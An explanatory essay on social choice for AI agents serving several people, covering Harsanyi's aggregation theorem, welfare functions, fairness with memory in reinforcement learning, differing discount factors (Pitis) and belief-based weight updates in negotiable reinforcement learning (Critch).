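Ana is also indifferent between a utility of a for certain and a gamble that gives her best outcome, worth 1, with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Ben gets 0 either way, the group's utility must be the same for both options, so G(a, 0) = a × G(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben, and the group's utility is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities, with weights G(1, 0) and G(0, 1).

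In the first toss Ana and Ben win or lose together, and in the second only one of them wins. Neither of them cares about this difference, and the theorem depends on treating it as irrelevant for that reason. The proof also requires outcomes such as (a, 0) to be possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it, and that proofs without it may not determine a unique set of weights.

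If each person's utility is a return with the same discount factor, a designer can multiply each person's reward by a weight and add the results at every step, and the total is still a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states the theorem for policies and notes that the same weights apply in every state. The department therefore can't raise Ana's weight in the month before her thesis is due. If the deadline matters, it has to appear in her utilities.

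Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Pitis permits them in case a member of the group is a sociopath, whose wishes the others may want to count against an option. The weights are all positive if the group also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the reverse.

### Three welfare functions

The theorem says that suitable weights exist but not what they are. Equal weights are an obvious choice, but they mean nothing until Ana's utilities and Ben's have a common unit. Suppose the department is choosing between three schedules, X, Y and Z, with these utilities:

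| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The last three columns show the best-known social welfare functions. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the two people's utilities and is highest for X. Nash welfare is the product of their utilities and is highest for Y. Maximin welfare, often called Rawlsian, is the utility of the worse-off person and is highest for Z.

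The product responds to proportional changes. Moving from X to Y multiplies Ben's utility by 3 and Ana's by 0.6, so the product rises by a factor of 1.8. Moving from Y to Z multiplies Ben's utility by 1.33 and Ana's by 0.67, so the product falls.

Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3, or adding 10 to them, leaves his preferences unchanged. The next table shows which schedule each rule then selects.

| Rule | Original numbers | Ben's numbers × 3 | Ben's numbers + 10 |
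|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X | Z | X |
| Product | Y | Y | X |
| Minimum | Z | Y | X |

After the multiplication the sums are 13, 15 and 16, so the utilitarian choice changes from Ana's best schedule to Ben's. Y now has the highest minimum and still has the highest product. Adding 10 doesn't affect the ranking by sum, because every schedule gains the same amount, but it changes the rankings by minimum and by product.

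Each rule therefore needs different information about the two people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that a sum requires comparable differences, such as whether Ana's loss from moving from X to Z exceeds Ben's gain. The sum doesn't require comparable levels, because the zero points don't affect how it ranks the options. Maximin does require comparable levels, because it depends on which of the two is worse off.

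The product requires neither, but it does require a meaningful zero for each person. Nash introduced the product as a solution to bargaining problems, where zero is what each person gets if they fail to agree, so the result depends on bargaining power. Suppose Ben could get a utility of 2 by taking his grant to another department. With his zero set there, X is worse for him than no agreement, Y gives a product of 6 × 1 = 6, and Z gives 4 × 2 = 8. The rule now selects Z, even though only Ben's alternative to an agreement has changed.

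### Comparing one person's units with another's

Many economists have held that comparisons between people's utilities are meaningless because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. Lionel Robbins made this argument influentially in 1932. Harsanyi thinks they exaggerated the difficulty. Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket is already comparing utilities. He assumes that differences in taste come from genes, education and experience, so a single function could in principle give anyone's utility from their situation and psychological characteristics. People know this function only roughly and will misjudge others, especially those from very different backgrounds, but these errors don't make the comparisons meaningless. He admits that some cases are hard. If a group claims to get great enjoyment from an esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't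 enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

A common shortcut is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst available option is 0 and their best is 1. With the three schedules, Ana's utilities become 1, 1/3 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 2/3 and 1. Each schedule's sum is then 1, so all three tie. Suppose someone proposes a fourth schedule, worth 4 to Ana and −8 to Ben. Nobody would choose it, but it becomes Ben's new worst option, which raises his utilities for X, Y and Z to 0.75, 0.92 and 1. Ana's stay the same, so X wins with a sum of 1.75. The rule is easy to manipulate because adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others wins.

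Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several ways to measure well-being directly, each of which relies on an assumption. One counts how many just-noticeable improvements separate two levels of pleasure, which gives more weight to people with finer perception. Another estimates how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match one person receiving a large one. Health economists use a version of this method, but it assumes that benefits to different people add up.

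A designer who distrusts all these methods still can't avoid comparing people's utilities. Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts the theorem's premises must act as if she compared utilities, whatever she thinks of such comparisons. A scheduler that chooses X over Z acts as if one unit of Ben's utility counts for less than two of Ana's. It's better for the designer to choose their relative weights openly than to let them depend on whatever scales the two sets of utilities happened to use.

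The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that, even with a common scale, a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Five units of well-being for each of two people then give a total utility of about 4.47, while ten for one and none for the other give 3.16. Adding utilities favours the equal division, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself, but say that, given the theorem, the group should give priority to those who have less if people are right to be cautious about risks to their own well-being.

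*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) answers Sen differently. It starts with an independent utilitarian ranking of sure outcomes and shows that an observer who obeys the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of the sum of utilities behind that ranking. This helps someone who already believes in such a ranking. Sen's objection still applies to a designer who has only people's answers about gambles, because those answers mix how much people value an outcome with how much they dislike risk.

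### Fairness before and after chance

Suppose Ana and another person both want the last microscope slot before a deadline. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has a utility of 0. The assistant can give the slot to Ana or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

| | Give it to Ana | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utilities (Ana, Ben) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 |
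| Product of expected utilities | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected product | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ in when the assistant applies the welfare function. The product of expected utilities measures fairness before the coin toss, when both people still have a chance of getting the slot. The expected product measures fairness after the toss, when one person has the slot and the other has nothing, so the product is 0 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that maximises the expected product is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin, giving Ana the slot and leaving the microscope idle.

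The economist Peter Diamond used a similar example against Harsanyi in 1967. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) sets out the argument. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, and is indifferent between giving it to A and giving it to B. By the independence axiom, it must also be indifferent between either of these and tossing a coin to decide. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives both citizens a fair chance. If they are right, the group's preferences shouldn't satisfy independence, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes they do.

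Harsanyi (1975) defended the axiom in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*. According to Epstein and Segal's summary, he replied that giving moral value to artificial randomisation leads to highly counterintuitive policies. A problem could arise after the coin toss. Suppose the coin comes up for Ana. Before handing over the slot, the assistant must again choose between giving it to her and tossing a coin. If it prefers the toss for the same reason as before, it never hands over the slot.

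The usual answer is that the situation has changed because Ben has had his chance. This is convincing, but it makes the value of giving Ana the slot depend on how the assistant decided to do so. Rewarding the assistant for holding a lottery and following its result, as in the previous section, preserves independence, but the designer then has to decide how much reward to give for a fair toss.

Epstein and Segal instead drop independence for the group and keep it for individuals. They require the group to prefer an even toss between two equally good options whenever people disagree about which is better. They also require it to be indifferent between, say, a toss that favours one such option by two to one and a toss that favours the other by two to one. Together with continuity and the stronger Pareto condition, these requirements are equivalent to a welfare function that is quadratic in people's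 expected utilities, increases with each of them and favours mixtures. An example is

W = a + b + ab

where a and b are Ana's and Ben's expected utilities. Giving either of them the slot is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin is worth 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. If Ana has a probability p of winning, W is 1 + p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

The conflict with independence doesn't depend on this formula. Under the product of expected utilities, giving the slot to Ana and giving it to Ben both score 0. Mixing each option half and half with giving the slot to Ben turns the first into the coin toss, which scores 0.25, and leaves the second as Ben for certain, which still scores 0. Independence forbids this, because it requires two equally good options to remain equally good when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*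 shows more generally that even very weak requirements of fairness before chance is resolved are inconsistent with the axiom.

The expected product does satisfy independence, since it is an average over final outcomes, but it fails Pareto indifference. Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from the coin toss for one slot. They expect the same from a toss that gives both of them a slot on heads and neither on tails, so both are indifferent between the tosses. But the expected product is 0 for the first toss and 0.5 for the second. People who think it is bad for one person to have what another lacks will welcome this preference for the second toss, but those who think the group has no interests beyond those of its members will not.

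A designer who uses a nonlinear welfare function must give up one of Harsanyi's premises, and which one depends on whether she applies the function before or after taking expectations. Pitis makes the same point about formulas that transform each person's utility before adding. If the individual and group utilities are both von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the transformation has to be linear. The order also affects whether a reward function can express the goal. Given a suitable state, a designer can write a reward for a high expected product of utilities, but no addition to the state will let her write one for a high product of expected utilities, because that goal violates independence.

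### Why fairness over time needs a memory

Repeated decisions remove some of this conflict. With two slots, the assistant can give one to each person without tossing a coin, and the product is 1. But it has to know who had the first slot. If it keeps no record and can't tell the two occasions apart, a deterministic policy gives both slots to the same person, and the product is 0. If it tosses a fair coin for each slot, each person gets one slot only half the time, so the expected product is 0.5, and a biased coin would lower it.

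A weighted sum doesn't need this, because an extra unit for Ana adds the same amount whatever she already has. Under the product, the value of an extra unit depends on what people have already received. If Ana has had 6 useful hours and Ben 3, one more hour raises the product from 18 to 24 if Ben gets it, but only to 21 if Ana does. If Ana had had 3 hours and Ben 6, giving the extra hour to Ana would raise the product more.

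Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, work out what an agent has to remember to be fair. They define a status function, which takes the history so far and returns a number for each person, such as how many doughnuts they have received. A welfare function then combines those numbers into one. The designer also has to choose whether to apply it only at the end (long-term fairness), at regular intervals (periodic fairness) or at every step (anytime fairness).

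One example is a delivery of 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 to each country every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so the plans are equal in long-term fairness. At the end of each month, the lower of the two countries' running totals is 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000 under the first plan and 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 under the second. The second plan is better in every month before the last, which matters because people can fall ill while they wait.

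If the scheduler treats Ana unfairly one week and Ben unfairly the next, scoring each moment and adding the scores counts two bad weeks, although many people would say that the weeks cancel out. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also define unfairness to each person as the gap between that person's status and the average, and add up each person's gaps over time before comparing people.

They prove that adding a finite memory to the state can make the status function Markovian if and only if the function takes finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states could compute it from the history. Counts that can grow without limit don't meet this condition. The restriction matters less in practice, because a run of 100 steps has finitely many possible counts. Once the state includes the memory, the designer can use the welfare of the current totals as an ordinary reward.

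### Training an agent on several people's returns

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of one number. Here the list has one entry per person, so each policy has a separate return for Ana and for Ben.

The simplest training method is linear scalarisation, which multiplies the entries by fixed weights and adds them. Any standard algorithm can maximise the result, but a weighted sum can fail to select a compromise. If Ana's weight is 1, schedule X scores highest when Ben's weight is below 2, Z scores highest when it is above 2, and all three schedules tie when it is exactly 2. If Y were worth 2.9 to Ben instead of 3, no choice of weights would make it score highest, though the product of the two utilities, 17.4, would still be the highest of the three.

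The designer could also train one policy for X and another for Z, and choose between them at random. Choosing X with probability 1/3 and Z with probability 2/3 gives expected utilities of 6 and 3, the same as Y. The product of the expected utilities is 18, but the expected product is (10 + 16 + 16)/3 = 14. A random choice is therefore a good substitute for a compromise only if the designer judges fairness by people's expected utilities before the draw, rather than by the utilities they end up with.

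Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximise the expected value of a non-linear welfare function of people's total rewards. They adapt Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return that follows each action in each state. Their version applies the welfare function when it updates its estimates, and it lets the agent choose differently in the same state at different times. They prove that this version converges. In their experiments it outperformed linear scalarisation, mixtures of the best linear policies, and policies that always act the same way in the same state.

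They also prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy for expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, including in environments small enough to list every state in a table. A convergence guarantee therefore doesn't mean the best policy can be found efficiently. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a related lower bound on regret, the welfare an agent loses while it is still learning. For n people and episodes of H steps, the regret for Nash welfare is at least proportional to n(H/2)ⁿ. With ten steps, each additional person multiplies that by at least five. Some of this growth comes from the scale of the product itself, which can reach Hⁿ if each person can receive up to 1 per step, so the bound looks less severe when regret is measured relative to the largest possible product.

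Putting past allocations into the state slows learning, because the same situation can occur with many different totals and the agent has to learn about each combination. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, speeds it up. When the agent gives a customer a doughnut, FairQCM also calculates what would have followed if the earlier totals had been different, and learns from those imagined cases. It can do this because the totals affect the reward but not whether the customer turns up.

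Alamdari and colleagues tested FairQCM in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with some probability, and a doughnut for an absent customer is wasted. The reward at each step was 0 if the doughnut was wasted. Otherwise it was the sum over customers of log(1 + doughnuts received so far), which is a form of Nash welfare. They compared FairQCM with agents that stored each customer's total but did not learn from imagined cases, agents that stored only each customer's lead over the lowest total, and a neural network that learned what to remember. FairQCM reached the highest accumulated welfare. The network with learned memory beat some of the others and was quicker to stop wasting doughnuts.

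In a second test, a simulated bank lent to two groups with different credit scores. It lost reward in proportion to the gap between the two groups' loan totals, measured by number of loans, and had to make a profit margin of at least 10%. Every method met the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score. Both environments are small, and their designers knew exactly what the agent needed to remember.

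A complete record of past utilities can also be unfair. Suppose Ana uses the microscope alone for ten hours before Ben joins, and each hour is worth 1. A maximin scheduler with a complete record gives Ben the next ten hours, although Ana took nothing from him. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes multiplying each person's remembered total by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the latest utility. With a factor of 0.9, Ben gets five hours before Ana's next turn.

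The factor is mainly meant to make learning easier. If nobody receives more than 1 per step, a total without the factor can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps, while a total with a factor of 0.99 never exceeds 100. Rounded to whole units, the totals of ten people can form 10²⁰ combinations instead of 10⁴⁰. That's still far too many for a table, so the agent has to generalise between them, but the range of each total no longer grows with the length of the task.

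In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, an allocator distributed two items per step among ten simulated people. Two of them valued the items between 0.8 and 1, and the other eight valued them between 0 and 1, so an allocator that optimised only for efficiency would keep favouring the same two. Nine-tenths of the reward came from the change in welfare at each step and one-tenth from the utility of that step's allocation. Kumar and Yeoh trained a standard algorithm for a million steps, ten times per setting, with episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps.

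| Factor applied to the past | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | high inequality at every episode length |
| 1 (complete record) | effective up to about 500 steps, no better than no memory at 10,000 |
| 0.99 | low inequality at every length, for both Nash and maximin welfare |

Nash welfare needed less memory than maximin welfare, and a factor of 0.9 was enough. The maximin reward gives the agent less to learn from because it changes only when the worst-off person's position changes.

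A million training steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, so the agent also had the fewest complete runs on the longest tasks. The forgetful agents had equally few runs and still learned, which supports Kumar and Yeoh's explanation that growing totals caused the failure. Without forgetting, an agent that stored each person's lead over the lowest total might also have done well, because fair allocation keeps those leads small.

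Forgetting past allocations also has a moral drawback. With a factor of 0.99, an allocation keeps half its weight after 69 steps and about a thousandth after 690. Someone the system neglected for a long time therefore loses her claim to compensation if it then treats her equally for long enough. That may be acceptable for taxi rides, but Kumar and Yeoh say that complete records are especially relevant in long-term healthcare and education funding, where addressing historical disparities is crucial.

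*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) separates the interests of the organisation that decides from those of the people it decides about. It uses a German dataset of loan applicants, and each policy turns an applicant's predicted chance of repayment into a decision, without reinforcement learning. The lender's utility is its expected profit, while a social planner's utility depends on how well each group of applicants does. The method plots the best available combinations of the two utilities before anyone chooses a policy.

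When the planner used maximin, policies with a separate threshold for each group kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. When the planner instead penalised any difference between the groups, removing the difference entirely reduced the lender's utility to below 75% of the maximum. The penalty counts a gain for the better-off group against a policy, whereas maximin does not. If one policy gives two groups utilities of 5 and 9 and another gives both 4, maximin ranks the first higher, while the penalty ranks the second higher even though it leaves both groups worse off.

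Gupta and colleagues also found that, under the penalty on differences, policies that made some decisions at random gave more equality for the same profit than any deterministic threshold. They compare the groups' expected utilities, so they measure fairness before the random draw. Two applicants with the same score can still get different answers, and the one who is turned down may never learn that there was a draw.

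## Parties with different time preferences or beliefs

A weighted sum of several people's rewards works as a single Markov reward if they all discount the future at the same rate and agree on how likely each event is, but often they don't. One owner of a household robot may want results this week while the other is planning for next year, and the two may expect different weather. If the designer adds up their rewards anyway, the agent may keep postponing the plan it ranks highest, or miss a deal that both owners would have preferred.

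### Work and play

Pitis illustrates the problem of different time preferences with an agent that has two objectives and chooses each day between working and playing. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 towards one objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5 because the pleasure of play is mostly about today. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 towards the other, which has a discount factor of 0.9 because work tomorrow is nearly as good as work today. The value of a plan is the sum of the two returns.

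| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

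The agent changes its mind because delay reduces the value of play more than the value of work. Today, the agent calculates that playing tomorrow instead of working would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. Tomorrow, neither amount is discounted, so playing gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, and the agent plays.

Foreseeing this problem doesn't solve it. Suppose the agent on each day is a separate player who can't bind the others. If the other days' choices are fixed, playing today is worth 0.2 more than working, so always playing is a Nash equilibrium, like pushing in in the loading bay example. Always working can also be an equilibrium if each day's agent works when no earlier agent has played and plays otherwise, because playing today would then lower the total from 3.00 to 1.00. To follow that rule, the agent has to remember whether it has played before.

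Economists meet the same problem when a planner acts for people with different discount rates, as *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) notes, citing work by Jackson and Yariv from 2015. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) describes it for a company that pays dividends to many shareholders. Suppose half of them have a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and half have 0.9. On average, a payment keeps 70% of its value after one year, 53% after two and 43% after three. The first year of waiting therefore removes 30% of the value, the second 24% of what is left and the third 19%. The company will plan to be more patient in later years, but when those years arrive, it will be impatient again.

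This can happen even when the parties want the same things. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million a year each from then on. Their rewards are identical, but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives their discounted earnings in millions.

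| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice would expand the hotel immediately, and Bob would never expand it. Their total utility is highest if they wait exactly two years. An agent that recalculates the best time each year will always conclude that it should wait two more years, so it will never expand the hotel.

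### Why the discount factors have to be equal

Pitis proves that no cleverer choice of fixed weights avoids the problem. His impossibility theorem concerns several individual preferences and one group preference, which he asks to satisfy these conditions:

- *Von Neumann–Morgenstern*: each individual preference and the group preference satisfy the usual axioms for gambles.
- *Dynamic consistency*: each individual and the group rank plans for tomorrow in the same way today as they will tomorrow.
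- *Pareto indifference*: the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the group preference exists for any combination of individual preferences that satisfy the first two conditions, including people with different discount factors.
- *Sensitivity*: each individual's preferences can make a difference to the group's, so nobody has a weight of zero.

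If there are at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two, no group preference can satisfy all five.

The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Suppose the agent takes some action and then follows one of two continuations. Let D₁ be how much more Ana values the first continuation than the second, measured from the moment after the action, and let D₂ be the same difference for Ben. Their discount factors are γ₁ and γ₂, their weights are w₁ and w₂, and the group's discount factor is γ.

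By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is the weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's. Each of them discounts the continuation by their own factor, so the group's difference before the action is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. The immediate rewards cancel out because the action is the same. But dynamic consistency means that the group can also discount its own value of the continuation, and that value is a weighted sum too. The two results must agree:

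w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The next step is to find continuations about which only one person cares. Suppose there are three, with these values:

| Continuation | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0 |
| M | 2 | −1 |
| N | −1 | 1 |

Choosing M with probability 1/3 and N otherwise is worth 0 to Ana and 1/3 to Ben. Comparing this mixture with L gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1/3, so the equation reduces to w₂γ₂ = γw₂. Since w₂ isn't zero, γ = γ₂. An even mixture of M and N is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and comparing it with L gives γ = γ₁ in the same way. So Ana and Ben must have the same discount factor, which contradicts the condition that their discount factors can take any values.

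According to Pitis, earlier work on merging several reinforcement learning tasks assumed equal discount factors without justification. Some newer work drops this assumption. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), on training AI agents that use tools, gives each objective its own discount factor. It looks for policies that trade off the objectives well, but the theorem would apply to a designer who simply added up the objectives' returns.

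### Weights that change with time

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by

γᵢ/γ

where γᵢ is that objective's discount factor and γ is the group's. In the work-and-play example, let both weights start at 1 and let γ be 0.9. The weight of work then stays at 1, while the weight of play falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, after one day. On the second day play is worth 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 and work is worth 0.3, so the agent works, as it planned to.

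The reward for playing depends on how much time has passed, so it is no longer Markov in the original state. It becomes Markov if the state includes the current weights. This adds one number per objective to the state, far less than storing the full history.

In the hotel example, Alice's weight doubles relative to Bob's each year, so after two years it is four times his. Expanding then is worth 4 × 11 + 2 = 46, and waiting another year is worth 4 × 10.33 + 3.67 = 45, so the agent expands as planned.

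When the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so a step counter can replace them. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a policy that depends only on the current state and the step count can achieve the highest possible total. Eventually the most patient principal's weight outgrows everyone else's, and the agent can stop counting and follow the policy that is best for her, breaking ties in favour of the next most patient. Unless two discount factors are extremely close, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time.

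A designer might prefer a policy without a counter because it is simpler. In the hotel, the best such policy that doesn't randomise is never to expand, which gives a total of 13.5. Expanding with probability 1/4 each year gives about 13.7, still below the 14.1 achieved with a counter. (Bahmani and colleagues mistakenly give 1/4 as the probability of not expanding.) Leaving out the counter also makes the problem harder, because Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, even for two principals with identical rewards.

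The remedy doesn't determine the group's discount factor γ, which could be the highest individual factor or the value that makes the weights add up to 1 at each step. The choice doesn't affect which plan is best from a given starting point, but it does affect comparisons between situations with different pasts. Pitis calls the choice a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

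### Which condition to give up

Formally, Pitis keeps all five conditions but gives up the underlying assumption that the group's preferences about the future don't depend on the past. A critic who wants a Markov reward without any memory has to reject one of the conditions instead.

One assumption that could be relaxed is unrestricted domain. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that everyone ought to have, which would remove the conflict, but leaves the question open. In his own example, if play and work have the same discount factor, whatever it is, the agent compares 0.5 with 0.3 every day and always plays. Its behavior is then consistent, but the original objectives rank always playing last.

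Dynamic consistency is easier to doubt, especially for an agent that serves several generations, because whoever sets the preferences on the first day decides everything afterwards. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship. It may be acceptable between Ana and Ben. If Ben is impatient, he gives up later days that matter less to him and gets a high weight in the early days, which he cares about most. People who start to depend on the agent in thirty years have made no such trade. They may care about their present as much as Ben cares about his, but by then the weight of anything like play is close to zero. In Pitis's example, it falls below 0.3% of the weight of work after ten days.

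Even if every generation gets a positive weight at the start, a finite number of early generations still determine the outcome when utilities are bounded and the generations never end. Another approach ignores time and chooses the stationary policy that does best on average, which here is always to work. Pitis objects that playing on the first day would make the first decision-maker better off and hurt no one. No rule can always both satisfy the Pareto principle and treat all generations equally, so he looks for a compromise.

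A simple compromise is to reset the weights every N steps. An early decision-maker loses little, because distant rewards count for little. Playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth about 3.09, which beats always working whatever happens afterwards. But with a reset every N days, the agent plays every N days. Pitis prefers what he calls historical discounting, which moves the weights back gradually:

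new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (current generation's starting weight)

The number η ranges from 0, where each day's agent starts afresh, to 1, where the first generation's plan binds everyone. With η = 0.95 and unchanged preferences, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.58 after a day and settles near 0.11, while the weight on work stays at 1. The agent plays once and then works, and the preferences of later days still count.

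Pitis also tries this with changing preferences. Over the first ten days, the taste for play changes to a taste for occasional play. The new taste has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 for play only after a long enough break. The last column shows each plan's value under the first day's preferences.

| η | Best plan | Value on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
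| 0.5 | play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first day's agent gives up less than a tenth of a per cent of its value, and later agents get the occasional play they want, but only after 50 days. For a real agent, that delay would be the period in which people live under their predecessors' preferences, and the formula doesn't determine how long it should be. A similar question arises with the factor that Kumar and Yeoh apply to past allocations, although their factor gradually reduces the weight of what people have received, while Pitis's reduces the weight of what earlier people wanted.

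### Bets between principals

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. The group has to calculate its expected utility with one set of probabilities. If Ana and Ben disagree about the probabilities, the group can rank two options the opposite way from both of them.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy.

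No fixed weights make the robot follow it. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the colour, it compares 30r for giving Alice the cake, 20 for splitting it and 30(1 − r) for giving it to Bob. Whatever the colour, it splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3 and otherwise gives it all to the person with the larger weight. When r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of the options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. Even then, one person would expect at most 20.

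To find a policy that is Pareto efficient by the principals' own expectations, the robot has to evaluate Alice's utility with her probabilities and Bob's with his. Critch proves that it must also change their weights as it observes the world:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the principal gave to what happened

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Ben gives it 0.3. Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happens, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If it rains, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the weights become 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. If it stays dry, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, so the weights become 0.125 and 0.875. Ana expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69, and Ben expects the same average for his own weight. They can't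 both be right, but they can both be pleased with the agreement because each expects to gain weight.

This calculation is the same as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The agent behaves as if it had to find out which principal is right about everything, including what is worth pursuing. Critch calls this a fiction, since rain is no evidence that Ana's goals are better than Ben's. If the principals share their beliefs, the weights stay constant and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum. If they differ in both beliefs and discount factors, the agent can multiply each principal's weight by both that principal's discount factor and probability.

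Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. On a lake without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then the second principal's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. On a slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so her weight fell permanently to zero.

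### Whether the losing side has a complaint

Ben may feel cheated if his influence falls to 0.25 because of the weather. A defender of the bargain can reply that he accepted it knowing Ana's forecast, and expected to gain from it. This defence depends on the theorem's assumption that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If they disagree only because Ana has seen a weather report that would change Ben's mind, he hasn't knowingly accepted a bet against her. Critch recognises this limit and suggests that principals might trade information for weight, so that Ana would show Ben the report in return for more influence. That protects Ben from a bad bet, but he still gives up influence because he started with less information.

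The result is worse when one group regularly has less information than another. If the agent allocates medical care, people with poor access to news and expert advice will tend to make worse predictions, and the agent will tend to give their interests less and less weight over the years, although their need for care hasn't changed. Pareto efficiency doesn't rule this out, and Critch says that a usable agreement must also give each side at least what it could get without one.

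One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) raises a related objection in the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. The reviewer calls the idea "conceptually genius" but doubts that people would agree to it, because they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours someone else. The reviewer also doubts that people could state their beliefs precisely enough.

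Even a principal who accepted the bargain may want to leave once she is losing. Desai and colleagues estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each point on the lake. On the lake without slips, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then dropped sharply. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, therefore claim the benefits of such contracts only if the principals are willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

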